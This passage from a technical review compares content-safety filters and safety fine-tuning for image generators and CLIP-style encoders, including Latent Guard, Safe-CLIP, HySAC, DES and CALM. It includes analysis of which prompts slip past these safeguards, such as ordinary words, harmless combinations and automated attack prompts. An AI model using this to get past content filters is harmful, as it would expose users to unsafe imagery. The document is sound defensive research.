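5. It blocks the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold for any concept on the list.

The third step uses an operation called cross-attention. If the matrix Q is computed from the concept's tokens, and K and V from the prompt's tokens, then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h = AV$$

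where d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Each row of A contains weights that add up to 1. For the concept "murder", nearly all the weight should go to "murdered" and very little to "a", "man" and "gets". Latent Guard does this 16 times in parallel with different learned matrices and merges the results. The added network has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the text encoder, and checks a prompt against 578 concepts in about a millisecond.

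The researchers trained it on those 578 concepts and 32,528 pairs of prompts, each made up of an unsafe prompt and its harmless version. Training moves a concept's embedding towards the embedding of the unsafe prompt that contains it, and away from the embeddings of the harmless version and all other prompts in the batch. The table shows the share of test prompts that each filter classified correctly. "New concepts" were on the filter's list during the test but were not used to train it.

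| Filter | Training concepts, named | Training concepts, synonyms | New concepts, named | New concepts, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

Latent Guard loses only about four percentage points when synonyms replace the listed words. It also does better than the language model, which has seven billion parameters and takes 0.38 seconds per prompt.

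Training on harmless versions of the unsafe prompts helped most with synonyms. Without them, the probability that an unsafe prompt with a synonym scored higher than a harmless one fell from 0.914 to 0.607. For prompts that named the concept, it fell only from 0.985 to 0.922. Without the harmless versions, the network had probably learned to recognise the listed words and the topics around them. To tell an unsafe prompt from a harmless version on the same topic, it has to learn which part of the sentence makes the prompt harmful.

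The filter's accuracy still depends on how many concepts are on its list. On a separate collection of prompts, it classified 79.4% correctly with all 578 concepts, 60.0% with half of them and 54.8% with a tenth. Each concept seems to cover its synonyms and closely related terms, but not a whole category of harm.

The synonym test also doesn't measure indirect access, where an ordinary word leads to unsafe pictures. A synonym for an explicit term is usually explicit too, as when "brutalization" replaces "physical abuse" in one of the study's examples. The results therefore show only that Latent Guard can detect unlisted explicit words. Its training doesn't prepare it to detect ordinary words that lead to unsafe pictures, because both the concepts and the prompts in its training data are openly harmful text generated by a language model.

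### How Disciplined Diffusion compares a prompt with two sets

Latent Guard measures only how close a prompt is to something harmful. *Disciplined Diffusion* also measures how close it is to harmless prompts:

1. CLIP's text encoder embeds the prompt, and a small trained network moves the embedding to a new space in which harmful and harmless prompts are further apart.
2. The program retrieves the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones from a stored collection.
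3. It combines the similarities within each group into a single number, one for the harmful group and one for the harmless group.
4. A second small network turns these two numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1.
5. If the score is high enough, the generator draws the picture as usual.
6. Otherwise the program draws a provisional picture and disturbs it one patch at a time. It finds the patches whose disturbance most reduces the picture's similarity to the retrieved harmful examples, blurs them, and returns the result.

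An invented example shows how the second set can help. Suppose the prompt is "a nurse bandages a bleeding arm", and use three neighbours from each set instead of 11. The harmful neighbours have similarities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.20, and the first is high because it also mentions a bleeding arm. The harmless neighbours are other medical scenes, with similarities of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52. A filter that blocks any prompt with a similarity above 0.5 to a harmful example would block this one. A filter that compares the two groups' averages would let it through, because the harmful average is 0.35 and the harmless average is 0.55. If the harmless set had no medical scenes, its average might be only 0.3, and the second filter would block the prompt too.

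The researchers tested only nudity. On the same four sets of prompts as before, the complete system reduced the number of exposed body parts by 96.7% to 99.7%, much more than Stable Diffusion's checker did. But the study's figures are hard to reconcile. On one set of prompts, the reduction is 99.5% in the main comparison and 92.8% in a later test of the system's components. The retrieval steps reportedly flag 98% or more of the prompts in such sets, yet a version that blocks every flagged prompt reduces exposed body parts by only 74.5%. The program flags prompts that score below a threshold, so raising the threshold should flag more of them, but in one test the flagged share fell from 98% to 91%.

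The study gives no false alarm rate for harmless prompts. On 25,000 everyday captions, the system's pictures matched their captions almost as well as the unmodified generator's (24.45 against 24.56 on a CLIP-based scale). This suggests that the system doesn't ruin many harmless pictures, but an average could hide some unnecessary blurring. The patch selection method divides a picture's patches into two groups even if none of them is unsafe, so a harmless picture that reaches the last step will normally lose some detail, though this is a milder error than a black image.

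### How many flagged inputs are really unsafe?

As with MiShield, a filter can catch nearly everything unsafe and still flag mostly harmless inputs. Park and colleagues' classifier is a good example because they measured its error rates separately for safety-adjacent and general terms. Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unsafe and 1,000 are safety-adjacent.

| Type of input | Number | Rate flagged | Flagged |
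|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 94.5% | 94.5 |
| Safety-adjacent | 1,000 | 27.0% | 270.0 |
| General harmless | 8,900 | 3.4% | 302.6 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 667.1 |

The filter flags about 667 inputs, of which about 95, or one in seven, are unsafe. It misses only five or six unsafe inputs. Safety-adjacent inputs make up a tenth of the traffic but nearly half of the false alarms, so the filter would block people who write about medicine, history or martial arts far more often than others. A service with a million inputs a day would have about 57,000 false alarms daily.

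The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unsafe inputs are. With 1,000 unsafe inputs and 8,000 general ones, about 64% of the flags would be correct. With only ten unsafe inputs, fewer than 2% would be. In the original example, half of the flags would be correct if the filter flagged just under 1% of harmless inputs instead of 5.8% and missed no more unsafe ones.

Park and colleagues measured these rates on single terms and short phrases, not on user traffic. A real prompt mixes several subjects in one embedding, which can hide an unsafe word or add a suspicious one. At least seven terms, including "doctor", "nurse" and "cooking", appear in both the general and the safety-adjacent lists. If the classifier learned in training that these terms were harmless, the 27% figure is slightly too low.

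Latent Guard's results come from whole sentences, but they don't separate misses from false alarms. If its 13.2% error rate for named training concepts applied equally to unsafe and harmless prompts, it would flag about 1,400 of the 10,000 inputs, and about one in 16 of those flags would be correct. But its harmless test prompts closely resembled unsafe ones, so it would probably do better on everyday prompts.

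### Which filters work against association, resemblance and composition?

| Filter | Association | Resemblance | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Only by blocking the ordinary word everywhere | Misses it | Only by blocking the parts or listing each pair |
| Embedding filter on the prompt | Only if the prompt lies near unsafe text | Usually misses it | Unreliable |
| Embedding filter on the image | Catches it if the filter covers the subject | Catches it if the filter covers the subject | Often misses it |

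A prompt filter can miss an association between an ordinary word and explicit content even if it analyzes the text perfectly, because the generator may have learned that association from its own training pictures. The same prompt may then be safe with one generator and unsafe with another, and a filter that checks only the prompt can't account for the difference. An image filter instead compares the generated picture with the concept of nudity, which works equally well whether or not the prompt asked for nudity.

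When an image only resembles unsafe content, a prompt filter finds nothing to block, but the picture of the horse in ketchup may lie close to images of blood and injury in embedding space. Q16 might catch it, but Stable Diffusion's checker would not, because that checker doesn't cover violence. Blocking the picture is reasonable if the aim is to spare viewers a shock, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to stop people from requesting violence.

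Checking the image helps less when harmless concepts are unsafe only in combination, because each part of the picture still looks harmless. Stable Diffusion's checker caught none of the unsafe combinations in *TwoHamsters*. The illegal trade prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* are similar, because GPT-4o wrote them by listing things that people associate with such trade and combining them at random. LAION's detector caught 22.7% of the resulting images and Q16 caught 21.4%.

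Six vision-language models did even worse when the researchers gave them only the category's definition, recognising 2.2% to 5.2% of the images. When the question described what made a picture unsafe, such as cash hidden in a newspaper, they recognised 57.0% to 88.2%. The models could therefore often see the relevant objects, but didn't conclude from the general definition that these objects suggested a crime. These questions aren't a practical filter, because the researchers wrote them from human notes on what was wrong with each picture.

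Some pictures also leave out the fact that determines whether they show something unsafe. One person handing another an envelope of cash on a dark street looks the same whether or not the cash is for stolen goods, so a filter that uses only the image cannot distinguish the two cases.

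## Can the embedding space be made safer without losing its uses?

Several groups have changed the embeddings themselves instead of adding a filter, which leaves the encoder as it is. Any search engine or image generator built on the changed encoder then benefits. Most of these groups use fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a small new dataset. But all text passes through the same weights, so training on unsafe captions also shifts the embeddings of harmless ones.

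### Redirecting unsafe inputs to safe ones

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) wanted an encoder that gives an unsafe caption the same embedding as a cleaned-up version of it. To get examples of both, they took everyday photographs from MSCOCO, had a language model rewrite each caption to include something from one of 20 unsafe categories, and had an image generator illustrate the new captions. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets, each with a safe image and caption and an unsafe image and caption. Twenty people checked 1,000 sets and agreed that 89.6% of the unsafe captions were unsafe, but only 73.2% of the unsafe images.

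Let T₀ be the original text encoder, T the copy in training, t a safe caption and t* its unsafe version. Part of the loss is

$$-\cos\big(T(t^\star),\,T_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(T(t),\,T_0(t)\big)$$

The first term moves the unsafe caption to the original position of the safe one, and the second holds the safe caption in place. The image encoder is trained with the same two terms. Two more losses, similar to CLIP's original one, match captions with images. One pairs each unsafe item with its safe counterpart, and the other keeps safe captions and images together.

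To test the result, the researchers mixed 1,000 real unsafe images with 10,000 images from LAION-400M and searched the mixture with unsafe captions. They also searched a collection of captions with unsafe images. The table shows how often the top result was unsafe.

| Source of unsafe images | Text queries, CLIP | Text queries, Safe-CLIP | Image queries, CLIP | Image queries, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
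| NudeNet's training images | 57.1% | 8.4% | 65.6% | 28.8% |
| Pornographic websites | 55.2% | 9.8% | 57.4% | 24.7% |
| SMID (harm, discrimination and similar) | 47.8% | 16.7% | 41.4% | 34.5% |

Retrieval of unsafe content fell by more than 45 points for text queries and 30 for image queries on the two sexual collections, but by only 31.1 and 6.9 points on SMID. Poppi and colleagues report the larger reductions for all three settings, which is incorrect for SMID.

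The same test included a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a dataset already filtered for unsafe content. For text queries, its top result was unsafe 55.6%, 49.7% and 64.0% of the time, hardly better than OpenAI's model. The two models differ in more than the filtering, and all the queries were explicit, so this doesn't show whether filtering would help with ordinary words. But it is evidence against relying on filtered data alone.

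### What redirection costs

Safe-CLIP matched safe photographs from ViSU to their captions more accurately than the original CLIP, ranking the right caption first 45.3% of the time compared with 39.8%. The improvement probably comes from practice with this kind of caption, since a model fine-tuned only on ViSU's safe pairs reached 48.1%.

In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) measured average zero-shot accuracy across 11 image collections. Zero-shot accuracy is how often a model picks the right label for an image without training on that set of labels.

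| Model | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% |

The researchers offer two explanations for Safe-CLIP's 22-point drop. First, its contrastive losses push an unsafe caption away from every safe image in the batch except its partner, even if another image would fit equally well. Second, the partner may be a poor match. For example, an unsafe caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe caption about a cake next to some fruit.

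SafeR-CLIP looks for a better partner. For each unsafe caption t*, it finds the safe caption t̂ with the most similar original embedding, which in this case describes a child at a table with food. If V is the image encoder in training and v* the unsafe image, one of the losses is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(V(v^\star),T_0(t^\star))-\cos(V(v^\star),T_0(\hat t\,))\big]\Big)$$

The loss falls as the image moves away from its unsafe caption and towards the new safe one. The formula includes no other safe captions, so the loss doesn't push the image away from them. Training starts with pairs whose captions are already similar and adds harder pairs later.

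The method recovers 8.0 of the 22 points but stays 14 below the original. Fine-tuning on safe pairs alone caused a 7-point drop, so about half of the remaining loss may come from ViSU's narrow range of photographs rather than from the safety training. More varied safe examples might recover some of that half.

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues also built a new test set, NSFWCaps, because many of ViSU's pairs are poorly matched. They took photographs and captions from NoCaps, which includes many objects absent from MSCOCO, and generated unsafe versions. After filtering, they kept the 1,000 sets whose safe and unsafe captions were most alike. The average similarity between the two captions is 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU.

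SafeR-CLIP ranked the safe counterpart of an unsafe caption first 79.5% of the time on NSFWCaps, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. On ViSU, the rates were 27.9% and 14.5%. The large gain on NSFWCaps is partly due to how the test set was selected. It keeps the most similar pairs, which favours a method that redirects each caption to its nearest safe neighbour.

### A separate region for unsafe content

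In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues proposed keeping unsafe concepts but placing them in a separate region. Their model, HySAC, uses hyperbolic space, where a circle's circumference grows roughly exponentially with its radius, instead of in proportion to it as on a flat surface. Hyperbolic space therefore has much more room far from the origin than near it, which suits a hierarchy with a few general concepts in the middle and many special cases further out.

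HySAC's hierarchy has four levels. Safe captions are closest to the origin, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images. A caption comes before its image because many pictures could fit the same words. Unsafe content comes after safe content because the researchers treat an unsafe scene as a special case of the safe scene it came from.

Distance alone would not connect an unsafe caption to its own safe scene. Each embedding q therefore has a cone that opens away from the origin, with a half-angle of

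$$\omega(q)=\arcsin\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\|\tilde q\|}\right)$$

Here κ is the strength of the curvature, q̃ is the part of q that gives its position in space, and K is fixed at 0.1. If κ is 1, the half-angle is 30 degrees when q̃ has length 0.4 and 11.5 degrees when it has length 1. General concepts near the middle therefore have wide cones that can hold many special cases. A concept entails any other concept that lies inside its cone. Training adds a penalty when a safe image lies outside the cone of its caption, when an unsafe caption lies outside the cone of the matching safe image, and when an unsafe image lies outside the cone of the unsafe caption.

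At search time, the operator decides what an unsafe query should return. To get safe results, the program moves the query towards the origin until it reaches a boundary calculated from the average distance of safe items. Different boundaries give unsafe results. The researchers searched a mixture of ViSU's safe and unsafe images with unsafe captions:

| Model | Safe counterpart ranked first | Unsafe counterpart ranked first |
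|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 68.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 47.7% |
| HySAC, set for safe results | 30.5% | – |
| HySAC, set for unsafe results | – | 81.1% |

The safety cones are essential. Without the penalty that links safe images to unsafe captions, the 30.5% fell to 1.4%.

HySAC can also classify an image as unsafe if it lies far enough from the origin. On a collection of mixed content, it missed 6.8% of unsafe images and flagged 16.5% of safe ones. Some of these false alarms could come from the hierarchy, because a very detailed harmless image may also be a special case and lie far from the origin. If these error rates are right, the published accuracy of 78.9% is wrong, because accuracy would have to lie between 83.5% (the share of safe images classified correctly) and 93.2% (the share of unsafe ones). If half the images were safe, the error rates would imply an accuracy of about 88%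 for HySAC and 94% for an older CLIP-based classifier in the same comparison.

Another drawback, according to Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, is that hyperbolic methods do not currently work with downstream applications. For example, an existing image generator that was trained on CLIP's ordinary embeddings would need to be adapted to hyperbolic ones.

### Should unsafe knowledge be removed or kept?

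Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues argue that removing unsafe concepts makes an encoder worse at telling safe content from unsafe. Moderators need that ability, and so does anyone who wants to explain to users why a search returned something other than what they asked for. The argument for removal is that anyone who controls a model can use the knowledge left in it. With its unsafe setting, HySAC finds unsafe images more reliably than the original CLIP does, which illustrates the risk.

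The table above also shows that Safe-CLIP still represents unsafe concepts. For nearly half of the unsafe captions, it ranked the corresponding unsafe image first, about six times as often as the safe one. This may be partly because the generator made the unsafe images from those captions, so the two also share harmless details. Still, the dispute so far is between a model that deliberately keeps unsafe concepts and one that has only partly lost them.

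The experiments also don't include the most direct test of the argument for keeping unsafe concepts in the embedding space. Safe-CLIP is missing from the comparison of classifiers, so we don't know how much worse it is at recognising unsafe images. Training the same simple classifier on embeddings from CLIP, Safe-CLIP and HySAC would show this.

Many systems may not have to choose. A search engine could screen its images with the original CLIP and use a modified encoder only for ranking. This takes extra computation, but the ranking encoder then does not need to recognise violence. The dispute matters most when the same embeddings have to be used for both screening and ranking.

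### Retraining only the text encoder

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) presents Distorting Embedding Space (DES), a method that retrains only the text encoder and takes about 90 seconds. DES uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of the dataset built for Latent Guard.

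DES chooses targets in the opposite way to SafeR-CLIP. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the *least* similar safe prompt, with embedding s, and sets the target

$$s-\alpha\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

where n is the embedding of "nudity" and α controls how far the target moves away from it. Training moves the unsafe prompt to this target, keeps safe prompts near their original embeddings, and gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty text. Ahn and Jung assume that a larger displacement is harder for an attacker to undo. The price is that the picture may have nothing to do with the request. In one of their examples, an unsafe prompt produced a painting of a fox.

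NudeNet detected 851 exposed body parts in the images Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated from the I2P prompts. With DES it detected 16, of which 15 were feet, bellies or armpits. With Safe-CLIP's encoder it detected 404. On four sets of prompts from automated attacks, which search for text that gets past safeguards, DES cut the average rate of nudity from 78.0% to 0.5%.

Ahn and Jung claim that DES captures "implicit sexuality", which would make it a remedy for indirect access. The attack prompts give this claim some support, since many are written to avoid obvious words. But the researchers also found that the similarity between these prompts and "nudity" was positive before training and negative afterwards, so the original encoder already linked the prompts with nudity. A name that only the generator links with nudity is a different case, because its embedding may not lie near "nudity" at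 all.

I2P doesn't fill this gap, because the results don't separate prompts with explicit terms from those without. The main experiments also don't test names or everyday words. The evidence for disguised requests is strong, but the wider claim about implicit meaning remains largely untested. A fair test would use prompts that produced nudity even though people had judged them free of any sexual suggestion, and would check that the new pictures show what the prompt asked for.

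### Do the usual measures hide lost ability?

Studies of image generators usually measure lost ability in two ways. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to its prompt. Neither directly measures whether a picture has the right number of dogs or a vase of the right colour, and CLIP is a poor judge of such details, as the purple lemons example showed.

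*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, TIFA, based on questions about the objects, attributes, counts and relations in each picture. SAGE, in the last row, is the paper's own modified version of DES.

| Text encoder | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
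| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | – | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES improved the generator's FID but lowered its TIFA score by 6.2% overall and by 13.0% on prompts about food. The word "illusion" is a little strong for CLIPScore, which also fell by nearly 4%, but readers could easily dismiss that drop because it was only one point.

The researchers looked for the cause in the embeddings of harmless prompts. Their measure of spread is the average squared distance from the mean embedding. For B embeddings z_i of length one with mean z̄, this simplifies to

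$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2 = 1-\|\bar z\|^2$$

With many prompts, ‖z̄‖² is almost exactly the average cosine between two of them, so the spread, 1 − ‖z̄‖², falls as that average rises. DES reduced the spread to 0.80 of its original value. If the average cosine started at 0.51, as Liang and colleagues found for captions, the spread would fall from 0.49 to 0.39 and the average cosine would rise to 0.61. The generator would receive more similar embeddings for different harmless prompts, which makes it harder to draw the differences between them.

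Under DES, categories whose prompts kept fewer of their five nearest neighbours had larger drops in TIFA, with a correlation of −0.90. But there were only a few categories, and a bigger change to the encoder could cause both effects. SAGE provides better evidence. It adds two penalties to DES, one for lost spread and one that preserves similarities between neighbouring prompts. With SAGE, TIFA recovered most of the way, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the original.

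Four of the five researchers also worked on SafeR-CLIP, and they report that it follows the same trend. The earlier result for Safe-CLIP is similar: the model improved at matching ViSU's captions and photographs but lost 22 points of zero-shot accuracy. In both cases, a test close to the training objective missed damage that a more varied test revealed.

### Correcting only part of a prompt

CALM, the safeguard from Park and colleagues, avoids permanent damage because it doesn't retrain the encoder. It relies on a fixed list of matched pairs that a language model wrote in advance, each with an unsafe text and a harmless counterpart. If x is the embedding of the whole prompt, and u and b are those of an unsafe text and its counterpart, CALM calculates

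$$m=\cos(x,u)-\cos(x,b)$$

A positive value means the prompt is closer to the unsafe text. CALM combines the values within each category and selects up to three categories with a positive score. If there are none, it leaves the prompt unchanged.

For a selected category, the average difference between the unsafe and harmless embeddings gives a direction q, which CALM scales to length one. Each token has its own embedding h. CALM changes a token only if q · h + δ is above zero, where δ is a small safety margin equal to 5% of the token's length. When a token violates the rule for one category, the smallest sufficient change is

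$$h' = h-(q\cdot h+\delta)\,q$$

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows which prompts CALM corrects. Suppose there is one pair, with the unsafe text at (0, 1) and the harmless text at (1, 0), and the prompt has one token, so x and h are the same. An explicit text at (0.6, 0.8) has m = 0.2, so CALM corrects it. The direction q is about (−0.71, 0.71), and the token moves to about (0.74, 0.66), just onto the harmless side of the midline between the pair. The ordinary word at (0.8, 0.6) has m = −0.2, so CALM doesn't change it, although a search with this word ranked an explicit image first.

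Such a small edit may leave some unsafe meaning in the prompt, so CALM makes a second correction during the first 30% of the generator's steps. It compares the noise predictions for the unsafe texts with those for their counterparts and removes the part of the prompt's guidance that points in the unsafe direction.

With Stable Diffusion v1.4, CALM reduced the rate of nudity on three sets of attack prompts from between 80% and 96% to between 8% and 18%. It also worked on four newer generators, but least well on FLUX.1, where the rate fell from 73.4% to 43.0%. In a small ablation, the rate was 6.7% with the full method and 45.6% when only one fixed unsafe subspace was removed. Leaving out the text correction raised the rate to 28.9%, while leaving out the second correction raised it to 10.0%, an increase smaller than the variation between trials. CALM increased the time per image from 5.5 to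 7.7 seconds.

For everyday captions, FID worsened slightly from 24.53 to 24.68, and the CLIP-based score from 0.312 to 0.309. However, TIFA showed that these measures are too coarse. CALM changes nothing when it selects no category, so the differences imply that it intervened on some everyday captions. The main results don't include the number of captions affected.

### Were the methods tested on ordinary words?

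Mostly they were not. HySAC's retrieval tests used openly unsafe captions and images, and the other methods come closest to ordinary language with I2P.

| Method | What the study counted on I2P | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | Flagged images | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | Flagged images | 37.1% | 16.0% |
| DES | Exposed body parts | 851 | 16 |
| CALM | Unsafe rate over seven categories, 379 prompts | 37.8% | 15.9% |

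The studies used different settings and judges, so the rows aren't directly comparable. SafeR-CLIP reports a rate of 16.1% for Safe-CLIP retrained under the paper's own conditions, so the newer method's advantage in retrieval did not carry over to I2P.

Safe-CLIP's results suggest that these methods work less well on less explicit text. The rate of flagged images fell by 86% for ViSU's unsafe captions, from 26.2% to 3.6%, but by only 38% for I2P prompts. A language model had rated 79.1% of the ViSU captions unsafe, compared with 13.9% of the I2P prompts. However, the smaller drop for I2P could also be because Safe-CLIP was trained on captions like ViSU's, or because I2P prompts are written quite differently, with many words about artistic style.

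Fine-tuning is also likely to miss some unwanted associations, because these methods keep safe text near its original embedding. If a harmless caption contains a word that the original encoder places close to explicit pictures, the caption still counts as safe, so training tends to preserve its position, including the link to those pictures.

Moving the explicit images could make harmless searches worse. Safe-CLIP should place an explicit picture of a woman close to an ordinary portrait. If it does, a search for "woman" is less likely to rank the portrait above the explicit picture. The results on real images are consistent with this. Unsafe images made up 1,000 of the 11,000 in the mixture, or 9.1%, and Safe-CLIP returned one first for 8.4% and 9.8% of queries on the two sexual collections. An encoder whose rankings didn't depend on nudity would do about the same. That is a large improvement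 for explicit queries, but it would be a new problem for harmless queries that used to return only harmless pictures.

The main retrieval tests of Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC could not show whether each method makes ordinary words more or less likely to return explicit images, because they ran only unsafe queries on mixed collections and ran safe queries only on safe collections. Running the safe queries on the mixed collections would show this and would need no new data.
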